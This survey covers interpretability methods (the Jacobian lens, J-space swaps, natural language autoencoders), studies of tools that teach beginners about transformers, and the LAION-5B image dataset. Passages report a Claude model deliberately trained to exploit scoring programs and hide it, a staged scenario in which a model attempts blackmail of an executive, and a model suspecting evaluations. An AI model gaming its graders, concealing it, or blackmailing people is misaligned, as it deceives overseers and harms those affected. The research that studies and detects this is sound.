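Pushing the stream towards "spider" may make "8" more likely in a question about legs and "silk" more likely in a question about webs. Averaging over many passages removes most of these context-specific effects and leaves the general tendency to produce the word "spider". The lens therefore lists words that a state makes more likely now or later in the text.

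Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens found the steps most reliably on all six, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. They consider this an advantage because they wanted the steps, not the answer.

Each row of W_U J is a direction in the stream that corresponds to one token, called the token's J-lens vector. In the example, the vector for "Paris" is (1, −1) and the one for "Rome" is (−1, −1). A real model has more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions, so you could build any state by combining enough of them. The J-space contains only the states you can build by adding nonnegative multiples of a few of them, usually at most 25.

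If the limit were one vector, the J-space in the example would consist of three rays. The J-space component of the state (1, −2) is the nearest point on those rays, 1.5 × (1, −1) = (1.5, −1.5). The remainder, (−0.5, −0.5), lies outside the J-space. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

### Replacing "spider" with "ant"

To swap two words, the researchers calculate how much of each word's J-lens vector a state contains and exchange the two amounts. The state (1, −2) is 1.5 times the "Paris" vector plus 0.5 times the "Rome" vector. Exchanging these amounts changes the state to (−1, −2), and the lens now gives "Rome" a score of 3, which "Paris" had before. In a real model, any part of the state that doesn't lie along these two vectors stays the same.

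Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". On 50 such two-step prompts, a swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The swap is unlikely to work only by changing the answer directly, as it could if the "spider" vector contained some "8". Swaps of the intermediate word took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth.

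Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. The team represented an intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over several prompts that implied it. The J-space component made up only about 10–15% of this representation, but swapping that component alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest worked on 28%, and on only 6% when the team also held the J-space component at its original value.

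The swaps do not always work. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing "France" with "China", which changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same procedure succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that single-token vectors do not match.

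### Disabling the J-space

Only some tasks use the information in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

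The team then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model still wrote fluently, and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Its performance barely changed on judging the sentiment of a text, finding an answer in a given passage and answering multiple-choice questions.

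The results for recall are mixed. Anthropic's summary lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that do not involve the J-space. Yet the impaired Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, as it did on translation, summaries and sonnets. The multiple-choice test also requires knowledge but supplies the possible answers, so recognizing a fact may depend less on the J-space than producing one does.

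The model's performance on school mathematics problems also fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

### Descriptions in prose

The Jacobian lens produces a list of single tokens. It can show "prompt" and "injection" but has no entry for "prompt injection", and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains activations in whole sentences instead.

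Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation ĥ. Training tries to reduce the average error:

$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

Both models are first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts, after which the reconstructions account for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. The reconstructor then learns by ordinary gradient descent, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. The verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. After full training, the reconstructions account for about 60–80% of the variance.

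As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Reconstruction is an imperfect substitute for that check, because the loss only compares the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, regardless of what the description z means. If the verbalizer wrote "rabbit" for every activation about Paris, and the reconstructor learned to turn "rabbit" back into such an activation, the error could be zero. In some early runs without the practice summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

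Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

A false description can also help reconstruct an activation. If a text concerns a Korean dynasty, naming a king whom the text never mentions still indicates the rough topic to the reconstructor. When the team deleted individual claims, removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text hurt more than removing unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which claims were false.

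### Tests against known answers

The team tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew some of what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only a little. On a classification test, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's descriptions rose from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also made many false claims about the text the model was reading, and these did not become less common with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true.

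These checks cover only claims about the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, avoids calling even an implausible description false. A description about dogs is probably wrong if the text is a baking recipe, but nobody can rule out that the activation had something to do with dogs.

The method helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

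A second success is harder to interpret. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents equipped with a verbalizer could work out the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activation. A verbalizer trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring programs.

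Other results were less favourable:

- In a test where Opus 4.6 often wrote openly that it suspected an evaluation, the descriptions showed this suspicion less often than the model's own text did. The team had sampled only 50 tokens per answer, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.
- For the rhyme about the starving rabbit, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the stream. This gave the intended rhyme only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on the older Haiku 3.5 with a verbalizer for a different layer.

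The method also takes a lot of compute. Describing a single activation takes about 500 tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens needs one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, many specialized systems in the brain work in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The J-space is similar because its contents affect what the model reports and are used in many different tasks, while routine processing mostly happens without it. The researchers do not claim that Claude has the whole architecture the theory describes.

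Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research but also list important differences. The brain keeps information active through loops between its regions, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers only once. The model does reread the text it writes, which provides a kind of loop. Claude also has no body, and no lasting memory of events that would give it a continuous self.

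Two of their doubts led to further experiments. One was whether information enters the model's workspace in the sudden, all-or-none way it does in the brain. To test this, the Anthropic team blended the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activation followed the proportions smoothly, but from about 38% of the model's depth it was close to one country or the other. The other doubt was that 25 active vectors seemed a lot compared with the three or four items that people can hold in mind. But when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six showed up in the lens at any one time, and one or two in any single layer.

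Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible AI consciousness, are more cautious in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They find strong evidence that some representations are especially available for reasoning and report, but not conclusive evidence that these form a unified workspace. The lens picks out directions that affect later words, so we should expect these directions to have large effects inside the model even if they have little else in common.

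The commentators also disagree about what a workspace would imply about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something. Butlin and colleagues distinguish this kind of access from subjective experience, and are very uncertain whether language models have any subjective experience.

### Is it a thought?

Anthropic states that the results do not show whether Claude feels anything. But it also writes that Claude has a word "on its mind" and "thinks" in its J-space, which arguably implies more than anyone measured. The lens measures how strongly an activation favours certain words, on average over many texts. Any further claim about those words depends on the evidence from each experiment.

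One experiment supports the fairly strong claim that Sonnet 4.5 represented a staged scenario as artificial and that this affected what it did. The scenario tempts the model to blackmail an executive, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. After the team removed the directions for these and related words, the model mentioned a test in 3% of its answers instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

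The evidence is weaker from a test in which the team told the model not to think about something. The forbidden word usually appeared in the lens anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials. Anthropic writes that this is "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse", and Dehaene and Naccache liken it to error monitoring in people. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "damn" may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. They could test this by using prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and checking whether "damn" appears mainly when it fails.

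## Transformer Explainer and PatchLens tested on beginners

Researchers made most of the pictures and readouts in the previous sections for each other. Other tools are meant to explain language models to people with no training, and a few of their developers have tested whether beginners learn anything from them.

The best-known explanations for beginners don't let them run a model. *The Illustrated Transformer*, a 2018 blog post by Jay Alammar, uses drawings and text. Grant Sanderson's 3Blue1Brown videos animate the same ideas and have over 7.5 million views, according to Cho and colleagues. Brendan Bycroft's *LLM Visualization* is a 3D model of a tiny GPT. Learners can zoom in on every matrix multiplication but can't change the prompt.

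*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) is meant to be simpler than the matrices but more informative than a chat window. The website shows animations of several open models, including OLMo 3 and Llama 3.2, generating text. It also shows how training compares a model's prediction with the actual next token. The animations use outputs recorded in advance, so learners can't type in their own sentences. High-school students at outreach events generally liked early versions, but nobody measured what they learned.

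### Near-perfect scores with ELIA

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tried to make researchers' methods easier to understand. ELIA is a website that analyses a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model in three ways. It draws a heat map of how much each input word affected each output word, a plot that places the prompt among known types of task, and a graph of features, similar to the attribution graphs made for Claude. A second AI model receives each picture, along with some of the numbers behind it, and writes an explanation.

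ELIA also checks the claims in these explanations, and 87% to 100% of them pass, depending on the type of analysis. It compares numerical claims with the data, but asks the model that wrote the explanation whether more general claims are plausible. In one published example, the model accepted a claim about the early layers because it matched "a well-established general principle", so such a claim could pass regardless of what the graph showed.

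In the user study, 18 computer science undergraduates tried all three analyses and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Novices got 95% right, students with some experience of language models got 98%, and experts got 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that ELIA helped novices catch up.

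That is a lot to conclude from this study. Nobody used the pictures without the explanations, and the questions were so easy that experience could make almost no difference. With only 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context.

The beginners found the heat map confusing and gave it a median rating of 3 out of 5 for ease of use. The three-dimensional PCA plot got 5 out of 5 for clarity. But such a plot, like the flat maps of embedding space, can seem very clear and still hide important differences.

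### What Transformer Explainer shows

Cho and colleagues' Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 in the user's web browser. When the user types some text and clicks "Generate", coloured bands show the tokens' embeddings passing from left to right through attention and the MLP to a list of possible next tokens. The width of a band shows how many numbers represent each token.

The diagram shows one block and one attention head at a time, and the user can page through the others. Clicking on attention opens an animation of the steps in the Eiffel Tower example, from the dot products to the softmax. Hovering over a cell shows its value.

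Users can also change how the program picks the next token. In one example, a low temperature gives the word "visualize" a probability of 73%, and a high temperature lowers it to 22%. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. If "Paris", "the" and "London" have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a k of 2 removes "London", and a p of 0.5 leaves only "Paris".

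The designers made some parts less prominent because machine-learning instructors told them the extra mathematics could overwhelm beginners. Normalization and activation functions appear as dots and residual connections as lines, and hovering over them shows a short explanation.

This is sensible for a first lesson, but a learner who mainly sees bands passing through one component after another could easily think that each component replaces its input instead of adding to it. The residual connections make the stream a running total, and the logit lens and attribution graphs both depend on that.

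### A blog, a video and a live model

Cho and colleagues tested Transformer Explainer on 90 people who were interested in generative AI but said they didn't understand it. They randomly assigned participants to the tool, a blog post by Alammar about GPT-2, or the 3Blue1Brown videos, with 30 people in each group, and gave them up to 45 minutes. Afterwards, everyone took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions on topics such as what queries, keys and values do and why a model has several attention heads.

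The Transformer Explainer group got 73.3% of the answers right, or about five out of seven. The blog and video groups both scored significantly lower (p = 0.021 for each comparison). If the tool had no advantage, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the tool. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-value to 0.042, still below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

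The exclusions are a bigger concern. The team removed 38 of the original 128 participants for signs of inattention or dishonesty. Some had failed simple questions about their material, such as what range the temperature slider had. Others had spent too little time on the material or rushed through the quiz.

Each of these rules is reasonable, but together they weaken the random assignment. The check questions differed between the groups, so if one group's were harder, the people left in it would be more attentive on average. Removing people for answering the quiz too fast also makes the selection depend partly on the test itself. Because the p-values are so close to the significance threshold, even a modest imbalance between the groups could affect whether the results are significant.

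The pattern of results still supports the tool. Its users did better than blog readers on output probabilities, which they could experiment with directly, and better than video viewers on the overall architecture. They did comparatively badly on the MLP, the only topic without its own interactive elements.

Video viewers scored lower than the tool's users but rated their own understanding about as highly. One viewer gave themselves 4 out of 5 but admitted to not remembering the details during the quiz. Cho and colleagues suspect an illusion of understanding, in which a smooth story makes people feel they have learned more than they can recall. They tested everyone immediately after the session, so the study did not measure how much any group remembered later.

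### Thirteen philosophy students and a logit lens

Someone can learn what attention and MLPs do and still not know how a model arrived at "Paris" for a particular prompt. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) set out to teach people how a model reaches a particular output. Before designing their tool, they held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students worked in a Python notebook and used the logit lens, which translates intermediate states into words, on Llama-3.1-8B.

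The beginners were most confused by the fact that the model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, not just at the end. An unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session. Chat windows don't show these predictions, only the finished reply.

The students also struggled to relate the rows and columns of the heat maps to the residual stream, and ten of the 13 said they were at most slightly familiar with such charts. Some also doubted that the lesson applied to the chatbots they knew, because the workshop used a base model that only continues text.

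Students could still find interesting things. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked highly in several layers before the model predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This might reflect a stereotype about jobs, but the student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions from it about the model's general behaviour. Several students asked for a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows.

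The students who had been most confident that they could explain how a model produces text left the workshop less confident. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction, because the same students made competent observations. That seems plausible, but the workshop included no knowledge test that could confirm it.

### Dragging Paris onto the Colosseum

PatchLens shows a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word that the logit lens gives for that token and layer. The models run on remote servers, so users can study much larger models than a browser could run.

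In the main example, the user runs two prompts on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The prompts are the same sentence, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and each stops just before the name of the city. In the first prompt's grid, the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 lists "France" first and "Paris" third. The user drags this cell onto the cell for the last token of "Colosseum" at the same layer in the second grid. PatchLens then reruns the second prompt with the copied state, and the model's prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

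This lets users do activation patching with a single gesture, but the gesture can mislead them. PatchLens copies the whole state, a list of 8,192 numbers that the word only roughly summarizes, while the user seems to be moving just the word. Lincroft and colleagues write that the experiment shows the output depended on the information in the words the user read, but patching a whole state can't show which part of it mattered.

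### An inconclusive comparison

Lincroft and colleagues then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer on 61 people with no formal background in AI. The 13 multiple-choice questions were more practical than those in the earlier study. One asked what it means when a model writes that it is "99% sure" the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. (The correct answer is that the model generated the percentage in the same way as the rest of the sentence.)

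| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated ability to explain the topics, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 34% | 10% |

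PatchLens users got 1.22 fewer questions right on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. Because the interval includes zero, Lincroft and colleagues don't say that Transformer Explainer taught more. They don't call the tools equally good either, because the interval also includes a substantial Transformer Explainer lead of more than two questions. The study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 2.20 questions. The interval does make a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question unlikely.

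Transformer Explainer probably prepared people somewhat better for this quiz, though other things could have produced or enlarged the gap. One question used the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer teaches, and the gap shrinks to 0.91 without that question. The Transformer Explainer group was also already more interested in AI. Including six people the team had excluded reduces the gap to 0.54. Nobody took the quiz before using the tools, so the scores don't show how much either group learned.

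The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while the other group wrote one. Many PatchLens users borrowed the form of an example and changed the content. One tutorial prompt has the model fill in a favourite colour that the user supposedly named earlier, which shows that the model has no information about the user beyond the prompt. One person tried the same with a favourite kind of pet. Another tested whether the model would continue a false pattern that began "Cats are made up of small mice."

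PatchLens's tutorial suggests trying a prompt of one's own in every unit, and the tool shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, so we can't conclude that it made people more curious. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded, and nine of its users never ran one themselves. In the earlier study, participants rated the ability to use their own text as one of the tool's most helpful features. People may value this option but not use it much unless a tool encourages them to.

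### Scores that fell without a lesson

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, with 605 participants. They assigned each person to one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, and how datasets reflect their makers' assumptions. For each topic, some used an interactive lesson, some read the same material as a PDF, and some got no lesson. In the interactive lesson on language models, people could hide a word in a sentence and see which words the model would fill in.

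Scores on the other three topics rose after the interactive lessons, but scores on language models fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues think the drop may be due to how the lesson presented them.

Neither explanation accounts for why the group that had no lesson also did worse. The questions after the lesson may simply have been harder than those before it. Some of the gains on other topics may likewise have had little to do with the lessons. On the dataset topic, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.67 with the interactive lesson and from 0.46 to 0.58 without a lesson. Across all topics, the differences between the three groups' final scores were not significant after the team adjusted for starting scores.

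People who took the interactive lesson on language models rated their own general AI literacy higher afterwards (3.77 out of 5) than before (3.56), even though their test scores had fallen.

### Predicting what a model will do

These studies measured whether people could recall the parts of a language model, how confident they felt and what they chose to try. None tested whether people could predict how a model would respond to a new prompt. Some of the PatchLens questions come closer to testing this, because someone who knows what text the model receives can predict what earlier text it can no longer use. But choosing the right description of a mechanism is easier than applying it to an unfamiliar case.

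Studies of how people use chatbots after a lesson are also inconclusive. In a study by Puppart and Aru, cited by Lincroft and colleagues, a short lesson on how a model works led people to ignore more of its correct advice but not more of its wrong advice. In a study by Clerc and colleagues, however, students became better at judging a model's answers after a two-hour workshop.

In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support, then predicted how empathetic, flattering or toxic it would be. The researchers compared these predictions with scores computed from the model's activations. On average, people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse.

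Half of them then saw the scores in a colourful circular chart. The chart increased their trust in the chatbot, but they didn't revise their instructions any more often than the others. They had made their predictions before seeing the chart, so the study can't show whether it would have improved those predictions. The activation scores are also only an indirect measure of behaviour, and the score for making things up was unreliable even in the team's own checks.

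*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without the model's explanation of its earlier answer and 63.4% with it, a gain small enough to be chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. This shows that a tool's designers can't rely on users' confidence instead of testing their predictions. Pictures of a model's internals might not fail in the same way, because these explanations were ordinary generated text.

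Such a test would be easy to run on PatchLens and Transformer Explainer. After the lesson, participants would predict a model's output on prompts they hadn't seen. A control group would spend the same time chatting with the model, since people may learn to predict a model just as well by using it.

Good predictions wouldn't prove that people had understood the mechanism, either. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski et al. (2026) asked people to predict the behaviour of algorithms other than language models. People whose idea of the algorithm was closer to the real one predicted more accurately on average, but 8% of participants got at least 80% right with an idea that matched it poorly or not at all. The test should therefore include some prompts on which a mistaken rule of thumb gives the wrong answer.

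## LAION-5B, an image dataset too large to inspect

The teaching tools show what a finished model does. People can also try to explain a model by examining its training data, if the developers have published it. For image generators, the main example is LAION-5B, a table of links to 5.85 billion captioned pictures that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it.

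Anyone could download the table, but it lists more pictures than a person could look at in a lifetime. Buschek and Thorp calculated how long it would take in *Models All The Way Down* (2024), a visual investigation for the research project Knowing Machines. Someone who looked at each picture for one second, eight hours a day, would get through 28,800 a day and 144,000 in a five-day week. All 5.85 billion would take 40,625 weeks, or 781 years without holidays. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that about 700 million of the pictures may be duplicates. Skipping those would shorten the task by about 93 years.

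### From web pages to captioned pictures

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues describe in *LAION-5B* (2022) how they built the dataset from images with alt text in the web archive Common Crawl. Alt text is a description that the maker of a page can attach to an image, mainly so that screen readers can read it out to blind visitors. By using it, LAION got billions of captions without paying anyone to write them. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the pictures, each handling 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, 50 billion links would take four to six months.

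Much alt text says little about the picture, so the team used OpenAI's CLIP, which places pictures and texts in one shared space, to pick out the pairs that match. For a picture with embedding u and a caption with embedding v, the score is

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The program kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. For example, if the picture is at (1, 0) and an English caption is at (0.28, 0.96), the score is 0.28 and the program keeps the pair. If the caption is at (0.27, 0.963), the score is 0.27 and the program discards the pair, although the angle has grown only from 73.7° to 74.3°. The filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs.

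Each row of the dataset has a link to an image, a caption, the image's size, its CLIP score, and estimates of how likely it is to be watermarked or pornographic. The dataset doesn't include the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download them from the original websites.

### What the investigation shows

*Models All The Way Down* presents the dataset in a fixed order, with short texts, counts and sample pictures. One picture has the alt text "Garden center worker selling potted flower", which describes it well. Another has "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", written to help a shop appear in search results. Buschek and Thorp therefore argue that the captions reflect how search engines see the world more than how people do.

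The websites with the most pairs support this. Pinterest supplies nearly 155 million pairs, the shop platform Shopify 140 million, and the presentation-sharing site SlidePlayer 72 million. Pinterest users write alt text as captions, Shopify sellers write it for Google's search engine, and SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically from the slides. Together, the three sites account for only about 6% of the dataset.

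In LAION-5B, 937,489,831 pairs, or 16% of the total, have CLIP scores within 0.01 of the minimum for inclusion, so a cutoff 0.01 higher would have removed them all. Only 22,645 pairs score above 0.5. The samples with very high scores mostly show pictures of words that repeat the caption, so a poster with "Eiffel Tower" printed on it may well score higher than a good photograph of the tower.

Buschek and Thorp overstate their case when they write that the content of the images "plays no role at all" in the selection, since the score depends on both the picture and the caption. But the filter only checks whether the two match, so a cruel or stolen picture with an accurate caption passes. The investigation also can't show what the filter rejected, because the dataset lists only the pairs that passed. If CLIP is bad at recognizing some kind of building, most of the evidence is among the 44 billion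 rejected pairs.

About 40% of the captions are in English, according to Google's language-detection model CLD3. It labelled 39% as one of over 100 other languages and could not identify the rest. CLD3 also labelled 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, or about 114 for every speaker, but most of the samples shown on screen are in English or another language. English is therefore probably more common than CLD3's count suggests. The investigation's comparisons of captions per speaker, such as one caption for every 35 Swahili speakers, also depend on CLD3's accuracy.

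### Whose taste trained Stable Diffusion

LAION also wanted a subset of attractive pictures. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a small model that learned to predict how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The model multiplies each number in the image's CLIP embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. Some more complicated versions predicted the ratings slightly better, but the makers chose the simple one because they thought the images it picked looked best.

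Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the ratings came from:

| Training images | Number | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from an online competition | 255,530 | 210 | Members of the website |
| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| Pictures with logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

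For the AI-generated pictures, the 50 most active people gave 87.4% of the ratings. *Models All The Way Down* also singles out a 65-year-old engineer in Wisconsin, apparently one of the competition website's busiest reviewers, but one reviewer can't have had much influence on photographs with about 210 ratings each. The worry about a few people's taste is much more justified for the other two sources.

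The model then scored all the English pairs. About 1.2 billion pairs scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6 and 625,000 at least 6.5. (Buschek and Thorp mistakenly call the subset of 600 million the smallest.) According to Schuhmann, the developers of Stable Diffusion used the 600 million to train version 1. Schuhmann and colleagues report that the developers also used the full set of English pairs and a subset of high-resolution pictures.

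To find out which images the model scores highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, and none came from the museum's Egyptian, Islamic, African or Greek and Roman departments. Among paintings on the website WikiArt, the model gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, but to only 1 of 762 by Picasso.

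The cutoff for the attractive pictures used in Stable Diffusion was 5, though, and the contrast is less extreme there. Picasso's median score is 5.51, so at least half of the Picassos would have passed. The museum's departments still differ a lot. At least half of the European paintings would have passed (median 5.73), while at least half of the Greek and Roman objects would have failed (median 4.29). Some of this difference is probably because the model scores flat pictures higher than photographs of objects. The model is still in use, and NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier* recommends it for filtering and ranking images.

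### Models that choose the data for other models

The main claim of *Models All The Way Down* is that people use AI models to select the training data for later models, so the old models' blind spots can carry over to the new ones. The use of models to select data is well documented. Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP alone in three ways. LAION used CLIP to select the image-text pairs in LAION-5B, the aesthetic model took CLIP embeddings as input, and CLIP's text network turns the user's prompt into numbers. Some of the pictures used to train the aesthetic model to predict what people like came from image generators, including an early Stable Diffusion.

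OpenAI has never published the captioned images it used to train CLIP. Anyone can see which pairs were selected for LAION-5B using CLIP, but outsiders can't trace the biases in that selection back to CLIP's training data. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset inherits CLIP's flaws and biases.

The second half of the claim is plausible, but the investigation did not measure it. These counts don't show whether Stable Diffusion would generate different pictures without the 937 million pairs near the threshold. Testing that would require training two generators on data with different cutoffs and comparing their pictures.

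### Searching for a picture

A guided story gives readers an overview, but it doesn't let them look up their own photographs. Have I Been Trained, which a group of artists called Spawning launched in 2022, let people search LAION-5B with words or an image. PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022) describes its writer's search with a published photograph, which returned a 97% match and others from the same shoot. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* reports that a user called Lapine found private medical photographs of herself. Ars Technica then found thousands of similar patient photographs.

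A match shows that the link is in LAION-5B, but not that a particular model learned from the picture. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1, for example, used only some subsets of the dataset. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* points out that the table also doesn't record which page a picture came from. A link may also now lead to a different picture than it once did.

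People also have to suspect that their pictures are in the dataset before they search for them. Spawning collected requests to keep 80 million images out of Stable Diffusion 3's training data. But The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* reports that just over 40,000 requests were made directly through the search site. Most of the others came through platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock.

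Knowing Machines built a search tool, see:set, to let researchers explore a dataset by theme. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Schultz used it to search a subset of 40 million images for the word "copyright". One result was an 1806 drawing of Napoleon, whose caption assigns the copyright to McGill University, although it is far too old to be under copyright. Other captions named the wrong owner or one whose rights had expired. The search was good at finding such errors, but it could not settle who owns a picture. It is also a poor way to count copyrighted pictures, since many of their captions presumably don't contain the word.

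Few people would think to search for pairs that score 0.285, so it took an investigation to show how many there are. But Buschek and Thorp chose every example in their story, so a reader who doubts that the examples are typical has to check the data.

### Abuse material in the dataset

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, found more than 3,000 suspected cases, about a third of them confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before they came out.

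To help clean up the dataset, child-protection organizations in Britain and Canada supplied over 16 million hashes, which are short codes computed from known illegal files or their web addresses. LAION could compare these with the hashes of its own entries without opening any images. It removed 2,236 matching links, including 1,008 that Thiel had reported, and released the rest, about 5.5 billion pairs, as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024).

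LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, but the true total is unknown. The figure covers only material that the organizations already knew about. This kind of hash also changes completely if someone resizes or crops a picture, so the search could have missed altered copies of known images.

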